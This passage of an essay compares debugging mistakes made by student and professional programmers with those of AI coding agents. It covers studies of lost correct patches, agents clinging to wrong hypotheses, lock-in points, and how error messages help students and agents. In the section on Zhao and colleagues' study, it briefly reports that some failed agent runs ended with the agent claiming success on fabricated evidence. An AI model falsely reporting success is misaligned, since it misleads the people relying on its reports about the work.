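The calculation depends heavily on how likely a second bug is. If the chance were 2% instead of 30%, the original failure alone would cut the student's confidence from 70% to about 4%. Each of the first three BOTS puzzles had only one bug, so students who reached the fourth had good reason to expect a correct fix to solve it.

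Bugs can also cancel each other out, as in the trick of dividing by one less than the number of marks. If the student later corrects the loop, the answer changes from 7 to 10.5, so the correct edit seems to have broken the program.

Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether each edit had its intended effect, not just whether the whole puzzle is solved. This is good advice, but it requires the student to have predicted an effect. Students can also remove an edit temporarily, as long as they don't conclude that the idea behind it was wrong.

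### How often agents break a correct patch

Researchers can study how correct fixes get broken much more thoroughly in agents than in novices. In their November 2026 tests of every saved patch, Cim and colleagues also tracked whether correct patches stayed correct. They define termination lag as S − F, where S is the total number of steps in the run and F is the first step at which the agent's patch passes the benchmark's hidden tests. An agent that first has a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 46 has a lag of 16 steps, or 35% of the run.

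In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the median lag was 6 steps for GPT-6 Luna, 10 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 16 for Qwen3-Coder and 57 for Laguna-XS.2. The agents spent most of this time running tests and reading code. Source code edits made up 2% to 6% of the steps after the first correct patch, except for Seed-OSS on the harder Pro tasks, where the share was 19%.

The table shows what happened to the patch in runs that reached a correct one. There are no such figures for Claude Haiku 5.5.

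| Model | Tasks | Stayed correct | Broke, then correct again | Broke, ended incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Seed-OSS | Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Between 61% and 96% of these runs kept the patch correct throughout, and between 1% and 8% ended with a broken one. In every row, the agent repaired more than half of the patches it broke. Some of those breaks probably weren't mistakes, because an agent tidying up a working fix may leave the code broken for a step or two, and this method would count that as a break.

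GPT-6 Luna lost its correct patch more often than Qwen3-Coder did on the same set of tasks, but the difference may be due to task difficulty, since Qwen3-Coder reached a correct patch on fewer than half of the tasks, presumably the easier ones. Both Qwen3-Coder and Laguna lost more correct patches on the Multilingual tasks, where their first patches were also less often correct. Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, and Seed-OSS solved few of its tasks, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

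Lost patches account for only a small share of all failures. Qwen3-Coder ended with a broken patch in roughly 2 of its 500 runs on the Verified tasks, which is about 1% of its failures. Laguna did so in about a dozen of its 300 runs on the Multilingual tasks, which is 8% of its failures and the highest share in the four settings for which Cim and colleagues give overall solve rates.

Stopping at the first correct patch would have prevented all of these losses, but the agent cannot be sure when a patch is correct. Continuing to work also helps when the current patch is wrong.

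*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) reports that models break correct programs when researchers force them to keep revising, and it distinguishes programs that were correct at some point from those that are correct at the end. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct, and a round of revision fixes 2 of the wrong ones but breaks 6 of the correct ones. The number that have ever been correct rises to 62, but the number correct now falls to 56. If the round had fixed 10 programs instead of 2, 64 would now be correct, and the revision would have been worth it.

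### What a lost fix looks like

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for lost fixes in failed runs by comparing the agents' edits with the reference patch, the fix the project's developers made. They classified 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited at least half of the functions that needed changing. All the runs used the SWE-agent scaffold with 2025 models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families.

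In 97 of these runs (10.6%), the agent's edits at some point closely resembled the reference patch, but a later edit overwrote or spoiled them. A patch that resembles the reference can still be wrong, however. Only five of the 97 matched it exactly, apart from trivial differences such as spacing, and another 25 nearly matched it. Kim and colleagues submitted the five exact matches to the benchmark, and all passed the hidden tests, showing that the agent had lost a correct fix in about 0.5% of the 914 runs. The true share could be higher, because a patch can be correct without resembling the reference. Cim and colleagues avoided both problems by testing every version.

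The clearest case is a run of Qwen3-32B on a Django task, django-15277. The program applied a length check to text fields even if they had no maximum length. At step 34, the agent added a condition that skipped the check for those fields, exactly as in the reference patch. Fourteen steps later, still working from the correct hypothesis, it attempted the same fix by replacing a larger block of code and accidentally deleted an unrelated line that the program needed. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

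Another of their examples is less convincing. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the reference patch imported a more general type of figure and used it in a check a few lines later. GPT-5 made the correct import at step 48, but at step 70 it added an extra `.figure` near the check, and the tests failed. Kim and colleagues argue that the import alone would have been enough, but the reference patch also changed the check, so it looks more as though GPT-5 got only half of the fix right.

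They also describe 266 runs (29.1%) as "confused thrashing", in which the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of those edits survived. The discarded edits were not necessarily correct fixes. In one example, GPT-5 twice rewrote the correct part of a date-parsing function with the wrong logic. Its next two edits failed because the text it was trying to replace was no longer there, and it ended up patching an unrelated file.

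Thrashing occurred in 10.5% of the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter. Agents made a near-correct fix and later spoiled it in about 10% to 11% of runs regardless of length, with a median of six steps between the good edit and the bad one. This steady rate is evidence against the idea that agents lose these fixes because a long run produces more text than the model can handle well. Kim and colleagues suggest overconfident refinement instead, but this is a guess because they didn't measure confidence.

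Saving every version of the code that passes the tests would have rescued the five runs with an exact match, but only because the researchers had the hidden tests. A working agent would have only weaker tests. The researchers also estimate that running tests after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found one more case among older agents. They examined 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, even though each reference patch changed at most ten lines in a single file. On django-15098, whose reference patch changes only two lines, the best agent found a correct fix and abandoned it partway through the run. On 10 of the other tasks, the best agent chose the wrong part of the program to change, so it had no correct fix to abandon.

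### Whether the student evidence predicts this

All 22 students in the BOTS study eventually solved the fourth puzzle, but four of them had first gone back to edit a correct loop. A reader might have predicted from this that coding agents would also sometimes undo correct work, and they do. Depending on the model and the tasks, between 4% and 39% of runs that reached a correct patch later broke it. Most of those runs then recovered, as the students did.

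The students, though, undid a correct fix while another bug remained. The agents in Cim and colleagues' table had nothing left to fix, because Cim and colleagues count a patch as correct only when it passes all the hidden tests. An agent that repaired one of two bugs, saw the test fail and undid the repair wouldn't appear in that table. Some of the partial matches that Kim and colleagues found may be cases like this, but they looked only at failed runs and didn't separate these cases from the others.

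It is also hard to tell from a lost patch whether the agent gave up on the idea behind it. In django-15277 it evidently didn't, since it was trying to make the same fix again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures hypotheses only indirectly. The agent's written reasoning just before the damaging edit might offer a clue, but not proof.

Researchers could test this directly by planting two independent bugs in a program, choosing a test that fails until both are fixed, and counting how often an agent undoes its first correct repair. They could then also give the agent a separate test for each bug and see whether it undoes fewer correct repairs. If it does, the agent probably has the same difficulty as the BOTS students, who couldn't tell from a failing program that one of its bugs was already fixed.

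## Holding on to a wrong hypothesis

Programmers can also make the opposite mistake and keep a wrong hypothesis after the evidence contradicts it. For example, a student might blame the division in the averaging function, then set the divisor to 1 and get 14 instead of 21, which suggests the bug is in the loop. The student would be making this mistake if they kept adjusting the last line.

Most debugging involves a few wrong hypotheses, so having one isn't a fault in itself. The annotators of *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed agent runs automatically, sensibly marked a step as an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, not while it was still exploring several hypotheses.

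The student with the divisor needs to give up an idea that has already failed a test, which is a different problem from needing to notice a false assumption. A student who edits one copy of a program but runs another can test good hypotheses without getting anywhere, because it never occurs to the student to question whether the edited file is the one running.

Repeating a failed action is also different from holding on to a wrong hypothesis, because a programmer can keep the same belief while trying new actions. For example, someone who wrongly believes the bug is in the division can try five different formulas for the divisor without reconsidering that belief.

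These distinctions are hard to draw in practice because programmers choose which evidence to collect. In an experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and proposed only triples that fit the guess. These triples all fit the real rule too, which was only that the numbers increase. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this bias in language models, and distinguishes choosing poor tests from misjudging their results.

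The same thing can happen with the averaging function. Suppose a student thinks that the loop misses the last mark, when it really misses the first. The function returns 4.33 for the marks 7, 6 and 7, and 3.33 for 5, 5 and 5, just as the student predicts. Both hypotheses predict these results because each list begins and ends with the same mark. For the marks 100, 6 and 8, the student's hypothesis predicts 35.33, but the function returns 4.67. Until the student tries a list whose first and last marks differ, there is no contrary evidence to ignore.

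### Professional programmers in 1985

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, asked 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane to think aloud while debugging a COBOL program that printed a sales report. The program was supposed to print a branch, salesperson or customer number only when that number changed. Vessey deleted one line that switched off a "this has changed" flag, so the flag stayed on and the report repeated numbers it should have left out. Half the programmers got a version with a faulty branch flag and half got one with a faulty customer flag. They had the code, some input data, and the correct and faulty reports. When they proposed a wrong repair, they learned that it was wrong and carried on.

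Vessey first asked the managers which programmers were experts, and they mostly went by years in the job. She then made her own classification from the recordings by counting how often each programmer switched activity, went back to check the symptom, or jumped to a different part of the material. She reasoned that experts need to reread less because they can chunk code, meaning they take in a group of lines as one meaningful unit. She classified the eight programmers with the smoothest progress as experts and the other eight as novices.

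Vessey's method and the managers' assessment agreed on only 10 of the 16 programmers. Vessey's method explained 74% of the variation in debugging time once she allowed for which bug each programmer had, compared with 36% for the managers' assessment. The fastest programmer had been in the job for two weeks. Vessey's novices were working professionals, though, so her results don't directly describe people in their first year of programming.

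| | Experts (8) | Novices (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average debugging time | 15 min 40 s | 28 min 3 s |
| Proposed at least one wrong repair | 0 | 5 |
| Constrained by their own hypothesis | 0 | 4 |

The experts were less committed to their guesses than the novices, but no better at guessing the cause. Nine of the programmers stated 19 hypotheses between them, and only one programmer, an expert, named the faulty flag. Experts tended to read through the program and work out how its parts fitted together before they settled on a cause, which Vessey calls a breadth-first approach. Four of the novices went depth-first. They settled on a cause early and were so sure of it that they didn't properly understand the program or evaluate their proposed change.

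The novices looked at more of the program's modules than the experts did and went back to the faulty one more often, so working breadth-first doesn't mean reading more code.

The most common wrong hypothesis was that the program failed to blank out the printed line between records. It accounted for 9 of the 19 hypotheses and four of the eight wrong repairs. But the first part of the faulty report was correct, and it would have been wrong too if the program never blanked the line. Vessey observes that the programmers generally searched for a statement they believed was missing, without asking how its absence would affect the report.

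Three of the four constrained novices missed signs that their hypotheses might be wrong, so they fit the strict definition of the fault. Two of the four also kept proposing changes in the hope that one would work, which is closer to tinkering.

Vessey's method may have put people in the novice group partly because they held on to a wrong hypothesis, which weakens the comparison. A programmer who gets stuck on a wrong idea will probably propose a bad repair, hear that it is wrong, return to the symptom and reread the code, all of which raise the counts she used to identify novices. She acknowledges that nobody had checked the classification on other data. The groups are also very small. If four of the 16 programmers were going to be constrained regardless of expertise, all four would land in the same group by chance about 8% of the time.

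There is even less evidence about actual beginners. JoJo, the student who rewrote a suspicious piece of code, was slow to test his idea but dropped it when he saw evidence against it.

### When agents go wrong, and why

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the most detailed account so far of how agents' failures develop. They marked three points in each of their 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs: the decisive error, lock-in, and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

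The median gap between error and lock-in within a run was only one step, so an agent typically had less time to correct itself than the difference of about five steps between these medians suggests. Both figures can be right. For example, three runs with decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 12, and lock-in at steps 12, 7 and 13, would have a median error at step 7 and a median lock-in at step 12, but their gaps would be 9, 0 and 1, with a median of 1. In the real data, 39% of the failed runs locked in immediately, while 239 stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

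The annotators also gave each decisive error a single cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | What happened | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
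| Environment blocker | Something outside the agent stopped it | 8.8% |
| Output misreading | It misinterpreted command output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | It continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Premature action | It acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | | 0.6% |

The closest category to holding on to a wrong hypothesis is "ignored signal", at 4.1%. False premises were more than seven times as common. So these 2025 models failed much more often because of an assumption they hadn't checked than because of one they kept despite the evidence.

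This reading has some experimental support. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) looked for false claims in coding agents' reasoning, most of them about how existing code behaves or what a change would do, and corrected a key claim in a single message before the agent submitted its patch. The agent fixed the defect linked to that claim in 89.0% of cases, so it evidently didn't hold the claim very firmly. However, only 11.5% of the corrections resolved the whole task, partly because the patches had other defects. An agent may also accept a plain correction more readily than it would draw the same conclusion from a confusing test result.

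Agents looked more stubborn later in their runs. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, agents spent the period after lock-in mainly on the wrong problem. They recognised that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, then tried one plausible repair after another. These runs continued for a median of 21 steps after lock-in and accounted for 39% of all steps after that point. In another 15% of failed runs, agents kept repeating essentially the same approach. Those runs continued for a median of 17 steps and accounted for 29% of the total. In the remaining runs, agents mostly gave up, ran checks that could no longer help, or claimed success on fabricated evidence.

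Agents recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs. Successful recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took 12, so Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. A limit might save some computing time, but it may not make many more runs succeed, since long repairs could simply be the result of hard problems.

### A silent failure

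One of their examples shows how an agent can hold on to a false belief without ignoring any evidence. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had to build a website inside a repository, a folder tracked by the version-control program Git. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The move failed but printed nothing. Since `cd` normally prints nothing when it works, the agent assumed it was in the right place.

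The command was probably at fault. It searched for Git's hidden `.git` folder and passed the location to `cd`. If the search finds nothing, the command amounts to `cd .`, which stays in the current folder and counts as a success.

At step 6 the agent ran two Git commands to set up a branch (a separate line of changes). Git usually prints an error when run outside a repository, but Zhao and colleagues show no output for this step either. They mark it as lock-in, because from then on the agent built the entire site in the wrong folder. The next 16 steps produced no errors. At step 23 the agent tried to add the finished pages to the repository, and Git returned an error that there was no repository.

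For most of this run, the agent had a false assumption but no clear evidence against it, so it wasn't strictly holding on to a wrong hypothesis. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step 3. The agent never recovered, though even at step 23 it presumably could have found the repository and moved the pages there.

### Diagnosing large systems

Debugging benchmarks usually grade the fix, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent had the right hypothesis. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the diagnosis instead. It contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate to store data or run programs. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. There are 219 such blocks, with a median length of four lines.

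In the November 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the faulty blocks and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%. The 2025 model o4-mini found 42.1% with the same scaffold. Agents found the right file more often than the right block. GPT-6 Astra found 86.1% of the files. When a bug report had no error trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks if the report named the faulty function, but 65.6% if it named neither the function nor its file.

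Jiang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to tunnel vision, in which agents settle early on a plausible explanation and rarely revise it. Their main example is a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that keeps several servers in agreement. After a restart, one server had a change that the others had never received. Much of the bug report is about how the servers elect a leader, so agents tended to search only the folder containing the election code. The cause was in the folder above, in a function that shut the server down but left old data in memory.

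Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex started with similar searches for code that retained the data. In one, the agent kept reading about how servers synchronise and eventually blamed synchronisation. In the other, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", which led it to the right function. The unsuccessful attempt resembles the student who tests only lists that begin and end with the same mark, because the agent searched where it wouldn't find contrary evidence more than it dismissed any.

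To measure tunnel vision more broadly, Jiang and colleagues checked 124 runs to see whether the files in the final diagnosis were among the first two source files the agent opened. In 26 runs (21%) they weren't, and the researchers call these runs late recoveries. Only 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%) were late recoveries.

These figures can't show that agents would do better if they revised their ideas more often. They imply that 17 of the 44 unsuccessful runs (39%) also ended with a file from outside the first two. Runs that stayed with the first two files succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 35% for runs that moved on. Moving on probably didn't cause the failures, since agents are more likely to need a third file when the bug is hard to find.

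The files an agent opens are also a poor indicator of its hypothesis. An agent can replace its hypothesis without leaving the file, or open ten files while pursuing the same wrong one. 103 of the 124 runs used a scaffold that Jiang and colleagues didn't test with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the 21% comes mostly from other models.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) takes a cleaner approach. It gives a wrong hypothesis to agents that search through documents, then compares these runs with matched runs that start with no hypothesis. The effect varied between models. The wrong hypothesis could lead an agent to retrieve less of the contrary evidence, or to open less of what it retrieved. In some cases, the agent opened the contrary evidence and still gave the wrong answer. Only these last cases clearly show an agent holding on to a wrong hypothesis, and better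 searching wouldn't fix them.

Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with code, although only on six bugs. They gave a repair agent either no diagnosis, a diagnosis that pointed to the wrong code, or an accurate one. The agent edited the faulty block in 2 of 18 attempts with no diagnosis, never with the wrong one, and 9 times with the accurate one. The accurate diagnosis clearly helped, but the difference between 2 and 0 is too small to show that the wrong one did harm.

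### Measuring when a run is lost

All of these studies infer when the agent went wrong from the record of its run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) measures this directly by restarting failed runs from the middle. If an agent succeeds half the time when restarted after step 10 but never when restarted after step 11, then something went wrong at step 11, even if that step looks harmless.

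More formally, they define the value of a partial run as

V(t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t with its remaining steps

In a failed run, V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at zero. The drop at step t is V(t−1) − V(t), and the drops add up to the starting value. For example, if V goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0, the middle step accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 lost, or 60%. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total drop, and erosion otherwise. They first smooth the estimates so that random ups and downs don't count as losses.

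To estimate these values, Shen and colleagues reran each recorded command in a fresh copy of the environment and checked that it produced the same output. They then let the agent continue eight times from regular checkpoints, graded each result with the benchmark's tests, and added more checkpoints and repetitions where the success rate seemed to fall. The average failed run needed 331 continuations. The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It always solved 77 of the tasks and never solved 28. They analysed 47 failed runs on the 21 tasks it solved two to six times out of eight.

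The clearest example of a cliff is a run on matplotlib-25960, a bug in the spacing of subfigures in a plotting library. At step 5 the agent read the code for subfigures, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it decided that a different class, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and searched for that. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had adopted a wrong hypothesis and didn't abandon it in any of the continuations. It first stated the wrong diagnosis in full at step 17 and first edited code at step 23. Recovery may still have been possible after step 6, since zero successes in 32 attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as about 9%.

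In another run, on sympy-13877, a task from a mathematics library, the agent formed the wrong hypothesis at step 7 that a particular function was producing invalid numbers. It usually got past this idea, since 20 of 32 continuations from that step succeeded. In the recorded run, however, it kept pursuing the hypothesis, which hurt its chance of success much more than forming it had. That chance fell over about twenty steps and was close to zero by step 28. The agent applied the wrong fix at step 34.

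Erosion occurred in 30 of the 47 runs and cliffs in the other 17. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. This supports Vessey's warning about committing to an idea before understanding the program, although a large drop doesn't always mean that the agent adopted a wrong hypothesis.

Discarding the history also seems to help. For 30 of the failed runs, Shen and colleagues picked a point where a fresh start looked better than continuing, then restarted the agent from scratch eight times with the same number of steps left. It succeeded in 39% of these restarts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. Some of the difference may be luck, because they chose points where continuing had looked bad. A restart also removes every change the agent has made to the files, not just a wrong hypothesis. But the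 result fits the idea that an agent's earlier conclusions can hinder it.

The restarts also cast some doubt on labels made by reading the runs. Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most, and for about two-thirds of the labels it didn't fall at the marked step at all. A human annotator did somewhat better, but there was still no drop at 5 of the 10 steps where the researchers measured it. Their own method often misses the exact step too, finding it only 28% of the time in a test on simulated data.

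Zhao and colleagues also identified decisive errors by reading runs. Their annotators agreed closely, but all of them started from a draft by the same model, and people can agree on a step that didn't affect the outcome. The finding that failures start early is better supported than the exact median of step 7, because Shen and colleagues' restarts show the same pattern on a different benchmark. But the restarts covered only two fairly small models, so they don't show whether the best agents of late 2026 fail in the same way.

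### Is this more common than abandoning a correct idea?

The table compares the main figures for agents. Kim and colleagues' percentages are out of all 1,607 failed SWE-agent runs that they could classify, not just the 914 in which the agent edited the right functions.

| Fault | What the researchers counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Holding on | Decisive error due to ignoring contrary evidence (Zhao and colleagues) | 4.1% of failed runs |
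| Holding on | Mainly repaired the wrong problem after lock-in (Zhao and colleagues) | 24% of failed runs |
| Abandoning | Made an edit resembling the correct fix, then spoiled it (Kim and colleagues) | 6.0% of failed runs |
| Abandoning | Edited the right file at least three times but kept none of the edits (Kim and colleagues) | 16.6% of failed runs |
| Abandoning | Reached a correct patch but ended with a broken one (Cim and colleagues) | 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct patch |

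Kim and colleagues combine their two categories under the name "coherence collapse", which accounts for 22.6% of failed runs. The similarity to the 24% for repairing the wrong problem means little, because the benchmarks are different and Zhao and colleagues looked only at what happened after lock-in. The categories may also overlap, since an agent that repeatedly rewrites the right file without keeping any of its changes could easily be working from a wrong hypothesis about what the file should do.

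Any agent can adopt a wrong hypothesis, but only an agent that has found a correct fix can lose it, so Cim and colleagues' percentages can't be compared with shares of all failed runs.

I would guess from these figures that agents using 2025 models hold on to a wrong hypothesis more often than they spoil a nearly correct fix, because the 24% is well above the share of failed runs with a spoiled fix. But this counts every misdirected repair as a wrong hypothesis that the agent should have dropped, and some of those agents may have had little evidence against their diagnosis. With the stricter 4.1%, either failure could be the more common one.

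The comparison isn't possible yet for people. The evidence on undone fixes comes from a few schoolchildren playing a game, and Vessey's comes from professionals reading a COBOL program. Neither study counted both faults in the same people.

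## Misreading and ignoring error messages

An error message is often the first firm evidence that a program is wrong, and there are several ways to waste it. Suppose the last line of the averaging function divides by `num`, a name that the program never gave a value. Recent versions of Python stop with this message:

```
NameError: name 'num' is not defined. Did you mean: 'sum'?
```

A student who doesn't read the message may run the program again unchanged or start editing the loop. One who misunderstands it may think "name" means the function's name and rename the function. Another may understand that `num` has no value but wrongly conclude, for example, that the list of marks is empty. A student who follows the message's suggestion will replace `num` with `sum`. That is Python's built-in function for adding up a list, so the program will then try to divide a number by a function and stop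 with a different error. The correct fix is to divide by `len(marks)`.

These failures need different remedies. Better wording may help the student who misunderstood "name", but not a student who never looked at the message. These failures are also hard to tell apart in a log, because any of them could lead to a wrong edit.

### Jadud's error quotient

In *An Exploration of Novice Compilation Behaviour in BlueJ*, Jadud (2006) studied 161 students who were learning Java at the University of Kent. Over two academic years, his software saved a copy of each student's program every time they compiled it in the public computer rooms, recording more than 2,000 sessions.

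One student, whom Jadud calls Neville, had put a line of code between the first line of a method (Java's term for a function) and the bracket that opens its body. The compiler reported a missing semicolon there, but the fix was to swap the misplaced line with the bracket. Neville commented the line out, restored it, and changed the capitalization of a variable's name. Three of these edits took him less than five seconds each, and Jadud suspects he was working too fast to read and understand the message. Adding the semicolon wouldn't have helped, because it would have left the method without a body, which is another error.

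Another student, Ron, got a message that the compiler couldn't find a variable called `note`. He compiled the unchanged program three more times in thirty seconds, then commented out the whole method and didn't return to it that session.

To compare sessions like these, Jadud devised the error quotient. It scores each pair of consecutive compilations. A pair scores 0 unless both compilations ended in an error. If both did, it scores:

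- 2 points for the two errors
- 3 more if the errors are of the same type
- 3 more if they are on the same line, give or take one
- 1 more if the student edited the same place both times

The maximum is 9. Each score is divided by 9, and the average over all pairs is the error quotient for the session. Here is an invented session of five compilations:

| Compilation | Result | Line of the error | Line edited beforehand | Score for this and the previous compilation |
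|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semicolon expected | 72 | 73 | |
| 2 | Semicolon expected | 72 | 73 | 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 9 |
| 3 | Unknown variable | 90 | 90 | 2 |
| 4 | No error | | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | Semicolon expected | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The four scores add up to 11. Dividing by 9 and then by 4 gives an error quotient of 0.31. A student who never has two errors in a row gets 0, and one who repeats the same error in the same place throughout gets 1. Jadud scored only sessions with at least seven compilations, so this one would have been too short. He described students with an average between 0.33 and 0.48 as middle of the road.

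Jadud's error quotient correlated with students' grades, but its weights are partly a matter of choice. When Jadud searched for weights that separated students more clearly, the best set gave 8 points for two different errors in a row and 11 for two of the same type. Repeating an error on the same line no longer added points.

The quotient is also a poor measure of whether students read messages. Jadud removed pairs in which the program hadn't changed, so Ron's three compilations without an edit don't count, though they are perhaps the best sign of an unread message. A student who reads every word but knows little Java can also score as badly as one who reads nothing. Jadud acknowledged this and wanted to measure students' behavior rather than their understanding.

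### What students think the words mean

Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2011), in *Mind Your Language*, tried to find out what students understood of error messages. They recorded the keystrokes of 60 students in six weekly laboratory classes, then asked four of them to talk while correcting faulty programs. The students used DrRacket, a programming environment for beginners that prints an error message and highlights the relevant code. Its developers, including Marceau and colleagues, had spent years refining the messages.

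In one program, a student had left out the bracket that closes a function's list of inputs. DrRacket therefore treated the next expression as another input, highlighted it and reported that it had expected a name. The student typed `name` inside the highlighted expression. The function already had an input called `name`, so the student may not have been copying the message. But the interviews also suggested that when a message mentioned a missing part, students felt prompted to supply it, even if the correct fix was something else.

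They misread the highlighting too. Three of the four students described it as marking where the problem was, at least when they were beginners, and one took it as an instruction to "fix the problem between these two bars." Marceau and colleagues checked every message in DrRacket's beginner language and found that the highlight had five meanings. Editing the highlighted code is the right response for at most two of them. In another, the highlighted code is fine and the problem is that nothing comes after it.

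The clearest case of misunderstood words involved the phrase "function body". A student had spent two and a half minutes on an error message containing it when the interviewer asked what the phrase meant. The student guessed that it meant the input. The interviewer pointed to the body of a different function, and the student then fixed the error. The hint explained only the phrase, so misunderstanding it was very likely the obstacle.

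Marceau and colleagues then quizzed students at three universities on 15 common terms from the messages, and received 163 responses. Students had to circle an example of each term in a short piece of code. More than half of them answered correctly for only four of the terms, although they had used DrRacket for at least a couple of months. Using a term in lectures raised its quiz score by 13.8%, so teaching the vocabulary helps, but not enough to make the messages clear.

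In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Error Messages Designed for Novice Programmers* (2011), Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi also published the rubric they used to judge students' edits after each error message. The rubric isn't specific to one programming language, so researchers could apply it to agents' edits too.

### Do clearer messages help students?

If students misunderstand error messages, rewriting the messages should help. *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter, 2014) tested this in a first-year Java course at the University of Auckland. One earlier student had made 31 attempts over nearly two hours to write a program that checks whether the sum of two numbers is odd, and never got it working.

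Denny and colleagues randomly assigned 42 students to see the compiler's own messages and 41 to see enhanced ones, which explained the likely mistake and showed a similar mistake next to its correction. Both groups did the same ten exercises. Students who saw the compiler's own messages submitted an average of 79.6 programs that didn't compile, compared with 67.3 for students who saw enhanced messages, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The enhanced messages also had no significant effect on students' longest runs of failed compilations or on how many attempts they needed to resolve three common errors.

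The students varied so much, however, that the study can't rule out a useful effect. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 46 fewer failed submissions per student to about 22 more, so the enhanced messages might have cut failures by more than half or increased them. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the ordinary version showed up to two errors at a time and the enhanced version only one. This may have let some students in the ordinary group correct two mistakes at once.

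Becker's *An Effective Approach to Enhancing Compiler Error Messages* argues the opposite, that enhanced messages do help. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that students often don't read the messages, which Denny and colleagues suspected had happened in their experiment. They also suggested that most of the errors were too simple to need explaining, or that students couldn't connect the examples with their own code. In a later experiment with a different grading tool, students understood enhanced messages better than standard ones when they saw them outside the tool, although earlier results from inside the tool had been inconclusive. So better wording can make messages easier to understand without making much difference to students who are hurrying through an exercise.

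Taipalus, Grahn and colleagues (2025) analysed 165 participants' opinions of error messages from SQL, a language for querying databases. Novices favoured messages that gave the exact position of the error, explained it in plain language and hinted at a fix. But these are opinions about what works, and a hint can go wrong, as it did for the student who typed `name`.

### Do agents use what messages tell them?

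Krishnamurthi, who worked on the DrRacket studies, has since run a similar test on agents. For *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) made six faulty versions of each of ten short programs. Every version had one type error, meaning it used one kind of value where the program needed another, such as a list in place of a number. A type checker can detect such errors without running the program. The table shows how often the agent repaired the program after receiving each of four kinds of feedback.

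| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and the place where the checker found the conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Types and the chain of expressions behind the conflict | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

More detailed error messages clearly helped Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, repaired nearly everything regardless of the level of detail, until Krishnamurthi and Flatt replaced the meaningful names in the programs with arbitrary pairs of letters. More detail then helped Haiku too, although its performance dipped when it saw only the conflicting types.

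Krishnamurthi and Flatt argue that agents, unlike people, don't skim or get tired, so languages could offer them longer messages. The results fit this argument, because an agent that ignored the messages wouldn't have benefited from the extra detail. But the experiment didn't include any people, and more detail sometimes hurt performance. On one faulty program, Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded in all ten trials when the message gave one location, but in only two when it gave the whole chain. The longer message may have led it to the wrong code. When Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded, it usually did so on its first edit, so better messages seem to have improved its first hypothesis more than its ability to recover from a wrong one.

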